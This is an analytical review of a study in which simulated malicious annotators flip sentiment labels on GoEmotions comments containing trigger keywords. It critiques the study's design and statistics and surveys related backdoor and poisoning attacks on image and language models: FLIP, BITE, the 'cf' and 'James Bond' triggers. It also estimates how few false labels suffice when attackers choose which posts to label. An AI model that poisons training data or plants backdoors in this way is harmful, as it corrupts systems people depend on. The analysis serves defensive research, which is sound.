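Ferdinan and Kocoń chose their trigger keywords from the 500 most frequent words in GoEmotions: "man", "guy", "fuck", "shit", "fucking", "guys", "hell", "reddit", "men", "god", "religion", "dumb", "government", "racist" and "subreddit". They don't explain why they picked these fifteen. Words such as "god", "religion" and "government" fit the political or ideological motive they mention. Neutral words such as "guys" fit it less obviously, but they make a useful test because honest annotators have little reason to call a comment negative just because it contains one. The list includes both "guy" and "guys", which suggests that the search matched whole words. A substring search would also have found "man" in "many" and "hell" in "hello".

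Comments with at least one keyword received 18,326 annotations, or 8.7% of the total. At the dataset's average of 3.6 annotations per comment, that is about 5,000 comments. Each keyword has just over 1,200 annotations on average, or somewhat more if comments with several keywords are counted once for each keyword. This gives the simulated attackers a reasonable amount of data to work with, though the average doesn't show how common each keyword is.

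Before publishing the comments, Demszky and colleagues replaced religious terms with the placeholder "[RELIGION]", but the annotators had seen the original wording. If Ferdinan and Kocoń ignored capitals and punctuation when they searched for the keyword "religion", they matched every comment with a masked religious term, and some of their simulated attackers reacted to a word that the real annotators never saw. The placeholder might also explain why "religion" was among the 500 most frequent words.

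### Turning annotators malicious

The attack borrows the idea of a trigger from earlier work on language models. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020), an attacker inserts a small number of examples into the training set so that a phrase of their choice triggers a desired prediction. Ferdinan and Kocoń instead change some of the annotations that real people made, without adding any examples.

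1. They randomly divide the annotators into two halves, a control group and an experimental group. The control group stands for honest users, and its annotations never change.
2. They select some or all of the experimental group as malicious annotators.
3. Wherever a malicious annotator labelled a text containing a keyword, they set Negative to 1 and the other three sentiments to 0.
4. They train the models on annotations from both groups, including the false ones.
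5. They test the models only on the control group's annotations.

Suppose two annotators, one in the control group and one in the experimental group, label the comment "thanks man, you made my day" Positive. If the experimental annotator is malicious, the training data may contain one Positive and one Negative label for similar comments. In the test, a prediction for the control annotator is correct only if it is Positive.

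Testing only on control annotators is the right choice for measuring harm to honest users, because a false prediction cannot count as correct by matching a malicious annotation. The control group is half of all annotators regardless of the number of attackers. When only 8 of the 82 annotators are malicious, the other 33 or so in the experimental group still contribute honest training data, but the test excludes their annotations.

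In the first experiment, everyone in the experimental group is malicious, but how often they corrupt an annotation varies, to represent people who label maliciously only some of the time. In the second, the number of malicious people varies, and they corrupt every annotation on a trigger text.

The second experiment also used texts without keywords. Ferdinan and Kocoń first removed annotations with no sentiment label and texts with fewer than three annotators, which reduced the annotations on trigger texts to 18,198. They then added the same number of annotations on texts without a keyword.

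| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations | 18,326 | 36,396 |
| Share on trigger texts | 100% | 50% |
| Malicious-annotator ratio | 50% | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% |
| Compromise probability | 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5 | 1 |
| Approximate corrupted share (ρ) | 0, 6.25, 12.5, 18.75 and 25% | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% |
| Corrupted annotations as a share of the whole dataset, before the test data are set aside | 0 to 25% | 0 to 25% |
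| Division of the data | 70% training, 20% validation, 10% test | by text and by annotator, with ten-fold cross-validation |
| Score reported | best of five runs | average over ten folds |

The corrupted shares in the table are estimates that assume malicious annotators labelled as many trigger texts on average as other annotators. Under this assumption, the corrupted share is half the compromise probability in the first experiment and equal to the malicious-annotator ratio in the second. A value of 0.5 therefore means a corrupted share of 25% in the first experiment but 50% in the second, and the strongest attack in the first falls between the 20% and 30% levels of the second.

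Actual workloads were very unequal. If they varied as much as Davani and colleagues report for their part of GoEmotions, a randomly chosen half of the annotators would supply an average of 50% of the annotations, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The highest corrupted share in the first experiment could easily be 22% or 28%. At the 30% level of the second experiment, the uncertainty is also about 5 points, half the distance to the next level. Ferdinan and Kocoń could have removed this uncertainty by counting the annotations they changed, but they report only the number of people and the compromise probability.

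### Training and scoring the models

All the models use DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that trains much faster and performs almost as well on language tasks. Ferdinan and Kocoń adjust all its layers during training, including the pretrained ones. For each text and user, a model outputs four numbers between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probabilities that the user would choose Positive, Negative, Neutral and Ambiguous. These numbers don't have to add up to 1 because a user may choose several labels.

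Training minimises squared error over three passes through the data, with a learning rate of 0.00005. The *baseline model* takes only the text as input, so its prediction is the same for every user. The two *personalised models* also take the annotator's identity as input.

The score is R², averaged over the four labels. It suits the task because the outputs are probabilities and training already minimises squared error, which is used to calculate R². It can also reveal damage to the probabilities that doesn't change yes/no decisions.

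However, a low R² does not necessarily mean a bad model. If honest annotators called half of the texts negative 10% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, a baseline model that predicted these rates exactly would still have an R² of only 0.19, because the rates don't determine which annotators will choose Negative on a given text. The baseline's scores on clean data are therefore modest, and how far they fall from there is more informative than how far they are from 1.

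In the second experiment, Ferdinan and Kocoń simulate a system that collects annotations while it runs. They use 15% of the texts for the first annotations from new users, 55% for annotations gathered during operation, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. They also divide the annotators into ten equal groups, or folds, and repeat the evaluation for each fold.

### Limits of the design

The first experiment can't isolate a keyword effect, because every text contains a keyword. The second experiment also includes texts without keywords, which would allow a comparison, but Ferdinan and Kocoń don't score the two kinds of text separately. They report R² for each of the four sentiments and the average, all calculated on the mixed texts, and they don't report an attack success rate.

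The mixed score could fall whether or not the model learns the keywords. Suppose honest annotators call 30% of texts negative, with or without a keyword, and the corrupted share is 50%. A model that learns the keywords predicts 0.65 for trigger texts and 0.3 for the rest, and loses 29 points of R² on Negative. A model that ignores the keywords predicts 0.475 for every text and loses 15 points. Both models give honest users worse predictions, but only the first has linked the keywords to the label. A separate score for texts without keywords would distinguish the two, because only a model that ignored the keywords would do worse on those texts.

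The added texts also complicate the comparison. Among annotations on trigger texts, Positive was the most common sentiment, followed by Negative, Neutral and Ambiguous. To even out the totals, Ferdinan and Kocoń took the most additional annotations from Ambiguous and the fewest from Positive. Negative is therefore probably more common on trigger texts than on the others even before the attack. This imbalance is the same at every attack level, so it doesn't explain why R² falls as the number of attackers grows. But it could lead a model trained on clean data to associate the keywords with Negative to some extent.

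Trigger texts are also far more common in the experiments than in GoEmotions, where they receive 8.7% of the annotations. If half of the annotators attacked the full dataset, they would corrupt about 4% of it instead of 25%. In the example above, the model that learns the keywords would then lose about 5 points instead of 29 on a test set drawn from all of GoEmotions. The experiments make the damage easier to measure, but their scores don't estimate the overall loss on a forum.

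Ferdinan and Kocoń corrupt the validation data along with the training data. Builders use validation data to compare settings and decide when to stop training, so when these data are corrupted, a model can look good by reproducing the attackers' labels. This setup is realistic for a platform that gets all its labels from the same crowd. A platform with even a small set of trustworthy labels would be in a better position, but the experiments don't show how much such a set would help.

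Some of the test sets are small. The first experiment tests on 10% of the data, or about 1,830 annotations, of which only about 900 would come from control annotators if the two groups are equally represented. If each test in the second experiment covers one fold of annotators and the last 15% of texts, it has about 270 annotations from roughly four control annotators. One unusual annotator could change a fold's result considerably, although averaging over ten folds reduces this problem. The first experiment also reports the best of five runs, which favours whichever model's scores vary more between runs. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.

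The researchers simulated malicious annotators by editing the records of honest ones, so they know what each person originally answered and can repeat the attack at different strengths on the same texts without asking anyone to sabotage a dataset. But the simulated attackers never overlook a keyword, and whether they corrupt an annotation depends only on a fixed probability. Real recruits might skip comments, mark only the ones they disliked, or label some trigger texts honestly to avoid suspicion. They might also care about only one word. Every simulated attacker targets all fifteen keywords at once, so the experiments can't show how well a group would do if it wanted only posts about "god" to look negative.

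## Measured effects on predictions for honest users

In the first experiment, the baseline model trained on clean labels accounted for about a quarter of the variation in honest users' labels (average R² of 24.87%). When Ferdinan and Kocoń made half of the annotators malicious and gave them a compromise probability of 0.5, R² fell by nearly half, to 13.56%. Average squared error rose less, by 15%, from about 75% to 86% of the variance of the labels.

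### How the score fell in the first experiment

R² fell by an average of 1.73 percentage points for each 0.125 increase in compromise probability up to 0.375. The increase from 0.375 to 0.5 lowered R² by another 6.12 points, more than the first three increases combined.

| Compromise probability | Approximate corrupted share (ρ) | Measured R² | Measured loss | Idealised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
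| 0 | 0% | 24.87% | – | – |
| 0.375 | 18.75% | 19.68% | 5.2 points | 4.1 points |
| 0.5 | 25% | 13.56% | 11.3 points | 7.2 points |

The idealised loss comes from the squared-error calculation in the section on corrupted labels, averaged over the four sentiments. The calculation assumes that honest annotators give each sentiment to 30% of texts and that the model starts with an R² of 25%. The result is reasonably close to the measured loss at a compromise probability of 0.375 but much too low at 0.5.

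Different assumptions about the honest labels would change the size of the idealised loss, but it would still grow with the square of the corrupted share. The loss should therefore be 1.8 times as large at a share of 0.5 as at 0.375, but the measured loss was 2.2 times as large. If the measured loss had followed the square law from 0.375 onwards, R² at 0.5 would have been about 15.6%, two percentage points above the measured score.

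Ferdinan and Kocoń suggest that the baseline can't converge properly when malicious annotations are frequent. That is possible, but each score is the best of five runs, so the problem would have to affect all five to lower the score. They report no training curves that would show whether this happened.

Uneven workloads could explain why the total loss is larger than expected. If the malicious half of the annotators supplied 56% of the annotations, the highest corrupted share would be 28% and the idealised loss 9 points. However, if the same people were malicious each time, uneven workloads would raise the corrupted share by the same factor at every compromise probability, so they wouldn't make the last step steeper.

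Some of the extra loss probably arises because false labels are spread unevenly across comments. A comment with three training annotations may by chance have no false labels or two, and a model that partly memorises its training data will reproduce this unevenness in its predictions for similar comments. At low levels of corruption, this error grows roughly in proportion to the corrupted share rather than to its square. It could therefore explain why the measured loss already exceeds the idealised one at 0.375, but it would make the curve straighter, not steeper at the end.

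Chance may account for the rest. With about 900 test annotations, an R² of 25% on a single label has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points. Averaging over four labels and using the same test annotations at every level both reduce this error, but a two-point departure from the square law is still weak evidence that training broke down. The overall fall of 11 points is much harder to attribute to chance.

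### The four sentiments in the second experiment

Ferdinan and Kocoń present the second experiment's scores for the baseline and the two personalised models as line charts, so values read from them are approximate. The baseline's average R² stayed close to that of the personalised models up to a malicious-annotator ratio of 30%, and was slightly higher than theirs at 10% and 20%. At 40% it was far below both. The chart's axis for average R² runs from about −0.1 to 0.25, which suggests that at least one model ended with a negative score. The baseline is a likely candidate, since it was one of the two weakest models at 50%.

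The chart's scale is widest for the Negative category, which the attack targeted. It runs from about −0.4 to 0.4, so at least one model probably fell to around −0.3. A model with that score has a squared error 30% larger than if it had predicted the average rate of Negative for every text. The idealised calculation predicts that a model that learns the keywords would lose 29 points at the 50% level, which would lower a score of 0.3 to about zero. If the lowest point on the chart belongs to the baseline, the actual loss was about twice the predicted one.

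The Neutral score unexpectedly rose sharply at a malicious-annotator ratio of 10%, then dropped at 20%. Ferdinan and Kocoń point out that malicious annotators always set Neutral to 0 on trigger texts, and that most honest annotators don't label those texts neutral either. At 10%, the few changed annotations agree with the honest majority, but at 20% they begin to outweigh the genuine Neutral labels.

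This explanation is incomplete because squared error is lowest when a prediction matches the honest proportion, not the majority. If honest annotators call 25% of trigger texts neutral, the best single prediction is 0.25, and a 10% attack makes it worse by lowering it to 0.225. The attack can improve the score only if the clean model's predictions were already too high. That could easily happen when the test annotators use Neutral less often than the crowd. The highest value on the Neutral scale is also only about 0.04, so the models were already predicting this category badly.

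But predictions that are too high can't produce both a large improvement at 10% and a decline at 20%. In the same example, a 20% attack lowers the prediction by 0.05. The score is worse there than at 10% only if the clean prediction was too high by less than 0.0375. This limits the improvement at 10% to 0.7 points on trigger texts and about 0.3 points over the whole test set, half of which has no keywords. A sharp rise on a chart that spans about 14 points is probably larger than this.

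Random variation between annotators is a plausible alternative explanation. The 10% level involves only eight malicious annotators, and some people in GoEmotions contributed very little. *Personalized Large Language Models* (2024) removed everyone with less than 5% as many annotations as the busiest annotator, which left 72 of the 82. On average, one of eight randomly chosen attackers would be among the ten removed. Each test fold also has only about four honest annotators, so a few people with unusual habits could move the score for a category that the model can barely predict.

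The Positive score also stayed fairly steady until more than 20% of annotators were malicious, then fell. Ferdinan and Kocoń describe a similar accidental agreement, but the square law alone would produce nearly the same pattern. If honest annotators call 35% of trigger texts positive, the idealised loss over the whole test set is 0.3 points with 10% malicious annotators, 1.1 with 20%, 4.3 with 40% and 6.7 with 50%. The losses at 10% and 20% are too small to notice on a chart.

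The models differed least on the Ambiguous category, although one personalised model did better than the others at 40%. Ferdinan and Kocoń call this category difficult to predict because ambiguity often depends on the rest of the Reddit thread or on the reader's cultural background. However, their charts suggest that the models did worse on Neutral, where the scale goes up to only 0.04, compared with about 0.35 for Ambiguous. Scores for Ambiguous may have been higher partly because many of the Ambiguous annotations added for this experiment came from texts without keywords, which makes the absence of a keyword a clue that a text is ambiguous.

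The attack also had fewer labels to change in this category, because setting Ambiguous to 0 has no effect on a text that the annotator didn't find ambiguous. If honest annotators call 15% of trigger texts ambiguous, the idealised loss is only about 2 points over the whole test set, even when half the annotators are malicious.

### What the significance tests compare

For the second experiment, Ferdinan and Kocoń report no significant difference up to a malicious-annotator ratio of 30%. Their t-tests compared different models at the same level of attack, for example the baseline with a personalised model when 30% of annotators were malicious. They did not compare the baseline trained on poisoned labels with the baseline trained on clean ones, so the result does not show that the attack was harmless up to that ratio. If the attack lowered both models' scores by five points, these tests would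 not detect the drop.

With 50% of the annotations on trigger texts false, the tests again found no significant difference between the baseline and one of the personalised models, because that model had deteriorated too. Ferdinan and Kocoń conclude that the effects of the attack become significant above 30%, but their tests compared the models with each other. The tests support a narrower claim, that the baseline was significantly worse than both personalised models at 40%.

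The same caution applies to the first experiment, where the baseline and a personalised model differed significantly across the compromise probabilities. The personalised model already scored higher on clean labels, so this difference doesn't show that the attack lowered the baseline's score. The baseline's fall from 24.87% to 13.56% is the evidence that it did, but no test of that fall is reported.

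The significance test used also made differences harder to detect. It treated the two models' results as independent samples, but in cross-validation both models are tested on the same ten groups of annotators, some of which are harder to predict than others. With ten folds, an independent-samples test at the 5% level requires a gap of about 0.94 standard deviations between the models' average scores. If the standard deviation between folds is 5 points, the gap must be about 4.7 points. The idealised loss for the baseline at 30% is about 4 points, so even a personalised model that was immune to the attack might not have been significantly better.

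A paired test would compare the two scores within each fold, removing the variation that both models share. The same method could show whether poisoning harmed a forum's model, which is what matters to the forum. One would subtract the baseline's poisoned score from its clean score in each fold and check whether the average difference is above zero. A confidence interval around that average would be more useful because it would show how large a loss the data can rule out at 10% or 20%.

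### Why 25% looks worse in one experiment than 30% in the other

The first experiment found a large loss at a corrupted share of about 25%, while the second showed a difference between the models only at 40%. Most of this apparent conflict comes from the texts without keywords, which make up half of the second dataset. A model that has learned the keywords still predicts those texts correctly, so the average loss over the whole test set is half the loss on texts with keywords. Because the loss grows with the square of the corrupted share, an attack on the second dataset needs a share √2 times as large to lower the overall R² by the same amount. A share of 25% in the first experiment therefore corresponds to about 35% in the second, which lies between two of the levels Ferdinan and Kocoń tested.

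If the model doesn't use the keywords and raises its Negative score for every text, only the overall share of false annotations matters. An attack would then need to corrupt 50% of the annotations on trigger texts to match 25% in the first experiment. The results don't show whether the baseline model behaved this way, but in either case 30% in the second experiment is a weaker attack on the average score than 25% in the first.

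The 11-point loss in the first experiment is the difference between two of the baseline's scores, while the 40% in the second is the level at which the baseline's difference from both personalised models was statistically significant. So neither 25% nor 40% is a threshold at which the attack begins to work. In the second experiment, the attack may have done considerable harm at 20% or 30% that the reported tests weren't designed to detect.

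### Measurements that are missing

Predictions for honest users became less accurate as measured by R², but R² does not measure whether the predicted scores rose or fell. Ferdinan and Kocoń do not report how far the predicted Negative score rose on trigger texts. If honest annotators give each sentiment 30% of the time, a loss of 11.3 points corresponds roughly to a root-mean-square change of about 0.15 in the predictions across the four sentiments. The same loss could come from a large rise in Negative alone or from erratic changes in all four.

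There are also no separate results for each keyword, so the average could hide a strong effect on "guys" and almost none on "shit". The two measures from the previous section, a separate score for texts without keywords and an attack success rate, are missing too.

All four measurements would be possible with the existing data. The researcher would train two copies of the baseline on the same texts with the same random settings, one on clean labels and one on poisoned labels, and save both models' scores for the test texts. For a keyword k, let P_k be the average Negative score on texts containing it, and P₀ the average on texts containing none of the keywords. The effect specific to k is then

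(P_k,poisoned − P_k,clean) − (P₀,poisoned − P₀,clean).

Suppose half the texts contain a keyword, 25% of the annotations on those texts are corrupt, and honest annotators label 30% of all texts negative. If a model learns the keywords, its score rises by 0.175 on texts with a keyword and does not change on the others, so the effect is 0.175. If the model does not learn them, its score rises by about 0.09 on both groups, so the effect is zero.

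This comparison requires only the two models' scores, not honest labels. GoEmotions contains roughly 340 comments per keyword on average, so a test set with a tenth of the texts would have only about 34 per keyword. That is probably enough to detect an average rise of 0.175, and cross-validation would let the researcher use every comment. Eisenstein's substitution test, with "goodness" in place of "god", would check whether the word itself causes the change. If it does, the substitution should lower the poisoned model's Negative score more than the clean model's. Attacking one keyword at a time would show whether the fifteen words reinforced each other.

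The researcher could also subtract one model's attack success rate from the other's, using the same trigger texts for both. The difference could be small even in the first experiment's strongest attack, because in the idealised calculation a corrupted share of 25% moves a text across a cut-off of 0.5 only if honest annotators already disagree about it. A forum might therefore lose 11 points of R² while its filter hides few additional posts.

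Jha and colleagues report accuracy on ordinary test pictures separately from attack success on pictures with the trigger. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) measures how often a poisoned model misjudges the sentiment of texts containing the phrase "James Bond", and repeats the attack with different poison samples and random seeds. It also tracks errors during training and finds that stopping early weakens the attack. Ferdinan and Kocoń trained every model for three passes through the data, so shorter or longer training might have given a different loss for the same false labels.

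### Whether the results apply to newer models

These results date from 2023 and come from DistilBERT, a small language model even then. No independent group appears to have repeated the keyword attack on emotion or sentiment data with a language model from 2025 or 2026. Ferdinan and Kocoń continued the work in a later journal study, which is better discussed alongside personalised models.

A larger model trained on the same labels would not necessarily be safer. If it fits the data better, it may reproduce the false average of the recorded labels more closely, but it might also memorise fewer individual errors and avoid the additional loss that DistilBERT seems to have suffered. A forum could also have a current language model classify posts from written instructions, without any training on the volunteers' labels, and this attack would then not affect it.

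Recent experiments with other kinds of poisoning offer only indirect evidence. Plant, Giuffrida and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Model Vulnerability to Poisoning Attacks in Low-Resource Settings*, found that BERT's performance dropped by more than 30% on average across their tasks when over half the training data was poisoned. That share is much higher than in either GoEmotions experiment, and their attacker can manipulate training examples, not just an annotator's labels. *A Compound Data Poisoning Technique with Significant Adversarial Effects* attacks sentiment classifiers with both label flipping and a second technique, so the results of its combined attack don't isolate the effect of false labels either.

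*From Theory to Practice* (2025) tests sentiment classification by models that receive a few labelled examples in the prompt instead of further training. The attack changes the wording of those examples, for instance by replacing words with synonyms or adding negations. It altered 67% of the predictions, yet the average F1 score rose from 0.17 to 0.18. Predictions were so inaccurate before the attack that changing most of them made little difference to the score. This is a good reason to report both changed predictions and accuracy for the keyword attack.

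The closest recent work on label-only attacks against language models is *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2026). It studies a different kind of label, people's choices between pairs of answers, which developers use to teach a model how to respond. The paper shows how an attacker can flip fewer choices and still get the intended effect, especially when the model that learns from those choices uses few features relative to the size of the dataset. This attacker carefully chooses which labels to flip, whereas Ferdinan and Kocoń's malicious annotators follow a fixed list of words.

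## Other experiments with label-only and word-trigger poisoning

The most striking results for attackers who change only labels come from image classification, where 2% of false labels can make a model misclassify almost every picture with the attacker's pattern. Whether a few percent of bad labels would also let a small group easily compromise any crowd-labeled text dataset depends on what else the attackers in these experiments could do.

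### Pictures with false labels

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Clean-Image Backdoor*, attacked image models that list every kind of object in a picture. Their trigger is a combination of objects that some pictures already contain, such as a person, a car and a traffic light. The attacker, a company that labels pictures for others, deletes "traffic light" from the labels of every picture that shows all three, so the trained model overlooks traffic lights in street scenes with people and cars. This is the closest visual counterpart to a trigger keyword, because the attacker does not alter the pictures and ordinary street scenes can cause the error.

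In MS-COCO, a collection of about 122,000 pictures, the attacker had to relabel only 1.5% of the training set. Two models then overlooked the traffic light in 89.1% and 96.1% of the test pictures with the trigger. Clean models already made errors on 9.6% and 36.6% of these pictures, so the rates count only pictures that a clean model had labelled correctly. On two smaller collections, the attacker relabelled the 5% of pictures with a person and a car, and succeeded on 85 to 94%. The 98% in the paper's abstract is the highest rate that any model reached during training.

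The attack succeeded less often as the combination grew from two objects to six, although the number of relabelled pictures stayed at 280. Chen and colleagues attribute this to pictures with only part of the combination, which keep their correct labels and train the model to still report the traffic light. A keyword attacker avoids this problem because a single keyword has no parts. But honest annotators also label texts with the keyword, whereas in this experiment the company relabels every picture with the trigger and nobody else labels them, so the corrupted share is 100%.

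The same paper includes a small test on text. From an archive of more than 800,000 Reuters news stories, each with one or more of 103 topic codes, the researchers chose stories with two particular commodity codes and removed the code for markets from them. With 5% of the data relabelled, the attack succeeded 91.6% of the time. The trigger is a topic rather than a word, and the attacker again controls every label on the stories that contain it. The test shows that a text model can learn a backdoor from changed labels alone, but it doesn't show what happens when only some of the labels on texts with the trigger are false.

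FLIP, the method that Jha and colleagues developed, starts from a model that already has a backdoor. They train this model on pictures with the trigger pasted in, and save its parameters θ at many points along the way. At each saved point they compare two possible training steps. A step on the altered pictures would lead to parameters θ′, and a step on the clean pictures with some candidate set of labels would lead to φ′. They then adjust the candidate labels to reduce

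‖θ′ − φ′‖² / ‖θ′ − θ‖²,

so that training on clean pictures pushes the model in nearly the same direction as training on altered ones. This produces graded labels, for example part truck and part deer. Finally, they rank the pictures by how strongly the grading favours a wrong class, and change the labels of those at the top of the list.

On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, FLIP achieved a success rate of 99.4% with 1,000 changed labels when the trigger was a faint wave pattern on pictures of trucks. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. With the same number of changed labels, the success rate was only 21.2% when the trigger was three altered pixels. Much of FLIP's effectiveness comes from its choice of which pictures to relabel, since relabelling randomly chosen trucks required roughly ten times as many false labels.

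FLIP also relies on access to the training pictures, and its success falls as the attacker sees fewer of them. This matters more than a wrong guess about the victim's model, though the model can still make a large difference. With 1,500 label changes, labels computed using one small network achieved 98% success on a similar network, but only 40% when the victim adjusted the last layer of a large pretrained model.

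*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes a simpler way to attack models that give each picture one label. The attacker computes a weighted sum of the colour values in each training picture's bottom-right corner, which on CIFAR-10 is a square of nine pixels, and gives the target label to the 5% of pictures with the highest sums. One network gave that label to 89.9% of new pictures whose sums were already high enough, but to only 48.2% of pictures that the attacker had slightly altered to raise the sum. For a small transformer, the type of network that most language models use, the rates were 62.7% and 39.1%. The higher rate in each pair is the relevant one for a keyword attack, because forum users also supply the trigger without the attacker's help.

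This attacker can set the threshold so that the number of pictures with the feature matches the number of labels he can change. If the feature were more common, some pictures with it would keep their original labels and weaken the shortcut. If it were much rarer, the model would have too few examples to learn from. A volunteer who picks "god" as the trigger can't control how often people use the word.

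In 2026 Xu, Yang and colleagues, in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, reduced the number of false labels further by using neural networks to find the trigger. They trained one network to generate realistic pictures with or without some natural feature, such as a certain background colour, and another to tell the two kinds apart. The second network picks the real training pictures to relabel, and the first later alters new pictures to give them the feature. With 0.5% false labels, the attack succeeded 92.1% of the time on average over six datasets, and accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points. Earlier methods with 10% false labels succeeded 50.9% of the time on average and lowered accuracy by 8.6 points.

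Xu and colleagues also tried choosing a trigger by hand, as a volunteer with a list of words would. They relabelled the darkest pictures in CIFAR-10 and trained a network to darken new ones. The attack succeeded 42.9% of the time with 1% false labels and 11.4% with 0.5%, while the full method achieved 100% in both cases. This suggests that an intuitive trigger can work poorly, at least for pictures. Darkness is a matter of degree, though, and may be harder for a model to isolate than a word.

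The models in these experiments lose accuracy because they misclassify ordinary test pictures that happen to have the feature, just as a trigger keyword causes errors on ordinary posts. Xu and colleagues consider this a drawback because it might reveal the attack. The forum's volunteers, however, intend these errors because they want the filter to hide other people's ordinary posts.

### Words and phrases as triggers in text

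Researchers use "label flipping" for two different attacks, so it is easy to cite figures for one attack in arguments about the other. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) uses the term for wrong labels without a trigger. It describes this attack as particularly effective against spam filters, where relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate significantly lowers detection accuracy.

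Gupta and Krishna (2023), in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, use the same term for an attacker who changes both text and label. Their attacker inserts the meaningless token "cf" into a negative sentence from a film review and labels the sentence positive. They trained a BERT classifier on 60,614 examples from SST-2, a collection of film review sentences. Altering fewer than 300 of these examples, or 0.5%, was enough for a 100% success rate, and accuracy on ordinary sentences didn't change.

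An attacker who inserted "cf" only into positive sentences, leaving every label correct, needed almost 3,000 examples. The training procedure explains most of this difference. When a positive sentence is labeled positive, its ordinary words already predict the label, so the loss is small and training does little to make the model rely on "cf". In a negative sentence labeled positive, "cf" is the only word that predicts the label.

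Gupta and Krishna's improved attack supports this explanation. They replaced words in positive sentences so that a classifier misclassified them as negative, kept the correct positive label, and inserted "cf". This cut the number of examples the attacker needed to about a fifth. It suggests that a keyword attack works mainly through false labels on texts such as "thank god, the surgery went well", and that a negative label on an angry post adds little.

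*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* used a trigger that people might write anyway, the film title "James Bond: No Time to Die". The attacker added examples to SST-2 and controlled both their text and their labels. When the attacker added 50 negative sentences that contained the title and labeled them positive, the trained sentiment model classified every negative test sentence containing the title as positive. The 50 examples made up 0.07% of the data, and accuracy on other sentences fell by at most 0.1 points.

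The main experiment in that paper hides the attack better. A search procedure replaces both words of "James Bond" in the added examples while preserving the examples' effect on training as far as possible. A search of the data for "James Bond" then finds nothing, but 50 such examples still made the model misclassify 49% of the negative test sentences containing the phrase. An annotator cannot do this, because it requires writing the texts. The attacker also contributes whole examples in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, which uses "James Bond" as a trigger too.

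BITE, an attack by Yan and colleagues, provides the best evidence on common words as triggers. The attacker changes texts but leaves all labels correct. The software repeatedly finds the word whose association with the target label it can increase the most, and a language model works that word into texts with that label wherever it sounds natural. In one example from film reviews, the first words chosen were "just", "really", "and", "even" and "film".

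One of the four datasets consists of tweets labelled with emotions, which makes it the closest to GoEmotions. The attacker altered 1% of the 3,257 training tweets, or about 33, with anger as the target. Of the rewritten test tweets whose correct label was another emotion, the model then classified 47.6% as angry. The rate on film reviews was 62.8%. When the attacker had no access to the rest of the training data, and so could not tell which words were already associated with the target label, the rates fell to 30.9% for tweets and 32.3% for film reviews.

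Common words can therefore serve as triggers, but BITE doesn't depend on any one of them. It can change or insert words equal to up to 35% of a text's length, about seven in an average tweet, and it rewrites the test tweets to include as many trigger words as possible. A forum user who writes "god" once gives the model a much weaker signal. The 47.6% may also include tweets that a clean model would have classified as angry after the rewriting.

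The attack by Jagielski and colleagues leaves the wording of texts unchanged but adds examples to the training set. If the target group has m honest examples, the attacker takes αm similar ones from a separate dataset and gives them all the same wrong label. The false share of the group is then

ρ = α / (1 + α).

To match a corrupted share of 25%, the attacker adds one false example for every three honest ones. To match 50%, the attacker adds one for every honest example, which doubles the size of the group. The researchers expect little damage to other inputs as long as the model can easily separate the group from the rest. A keyword should make this easy, although Ferdinan and Kocoń's scores on GoEmotions don't show whether it does.

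*Fragile Giants* (2024), a later study of attacks on groups, places these attacks between those that cause general damage and those that cause errors on a few known inputs. It defines the label-flipping version as a transformation of the existing training set. This version is closer to what annotators do because it doesn't require new examples.

### When a few percent of false labels is enough

The argument that a few percent of bad labels can compromise a crowdsourced text dataset uses figures from these experiments. It relies on some or all of the following premises, depending on the attack.

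1. Hardly any training example with the trigger has an honest label.
2. The attacker chooses which examples get false labels.
3. The attacker knows the training data or the model.
4. New inputs contain the trigger in the same form as the training examples.

The percentages of false labels can be so small because the trigger does not appear in honestly labeled examples. These percentages are shares of the whole dataset, but the model's response to a trigger depends mainly on the share of false labels among examples that contain it. In Gupta and Krishna's experiment, 0.5% of the dataset was close to 100% of the examples with "cf". For a dataset of emails, where "cf" was not rare, they had to use "cbfbfbfbcb" instead.

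This premise fails for common words. Texts containing the fifteen GoEmotions keywords account for 8.7% of all annotations, so false labels amounting to 1.5% of the dataset would corrupt only about 17% of the annotations on trigger texts. In the forum example, "god" occurs in 2% of posts, so the same 1.5% would corrupt 75% of the annotations on those posts. But if the platform assigns posts at random, three quarters of all annotators would have to be malicious to produce that 1.5% of false labels.

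The attack's effect depends heavily on whether attackers can choose which posts they label. Suppose the forum has 30,000 honest annotations, three on each of 10,000 posts, and attackers add 600 false ones, about 2% of the new total. A "report" button lets them place all 600 on posts that contain the trigger. If honest annotators call 30% of these posts negative and the builder keeps every annotation, the average prediction changes as follows.

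| Trigger | Share of posts | Honest annotations on these posts | Corrupted share | Negative score (0.30 before the attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare name | 0.2% | 60 | 91% | 0.94 |
| "god" | 2% | 600 | 50% | 0.65 |
| Fifteen common words | 8.7% | 2,610 | 19% | 0.43 |

If the platform assigns posts at random, the expected corrupted share is only about 2% in every row, and the score rises from 0.30 to 0.31. The argument therefore holds only if the attackers can choose which posts they label, whether the trigger is the name or even a moderately common word such as "god".

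A single labelling company is more dangerous than a crowd. It handles every text, so it can corrupt the labels of all texts containing a word of its choice. In this example, targeting "god" would require changing 2% of the labels. Chen and colleagues think such changes would pass for ordinary mistakes, and they cite an estimate that 30% of GoEmotions, Google's emotions dataset, is severely mislabelled. Their result applies reasonably well to a developer who sends all the texts to one contractor, but not to one who collects three independent annotations per text.

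FLIP and BITE depend on knowledge of the data or model because their attackers have to calculate which labels or words to change. A volunteer with a list of keywords doesn't need to calculate anything, so keeping the model secret would not stop the attack. But an attacker who targets a rare name does need to know, or guess, that the name occurs in the training texts.

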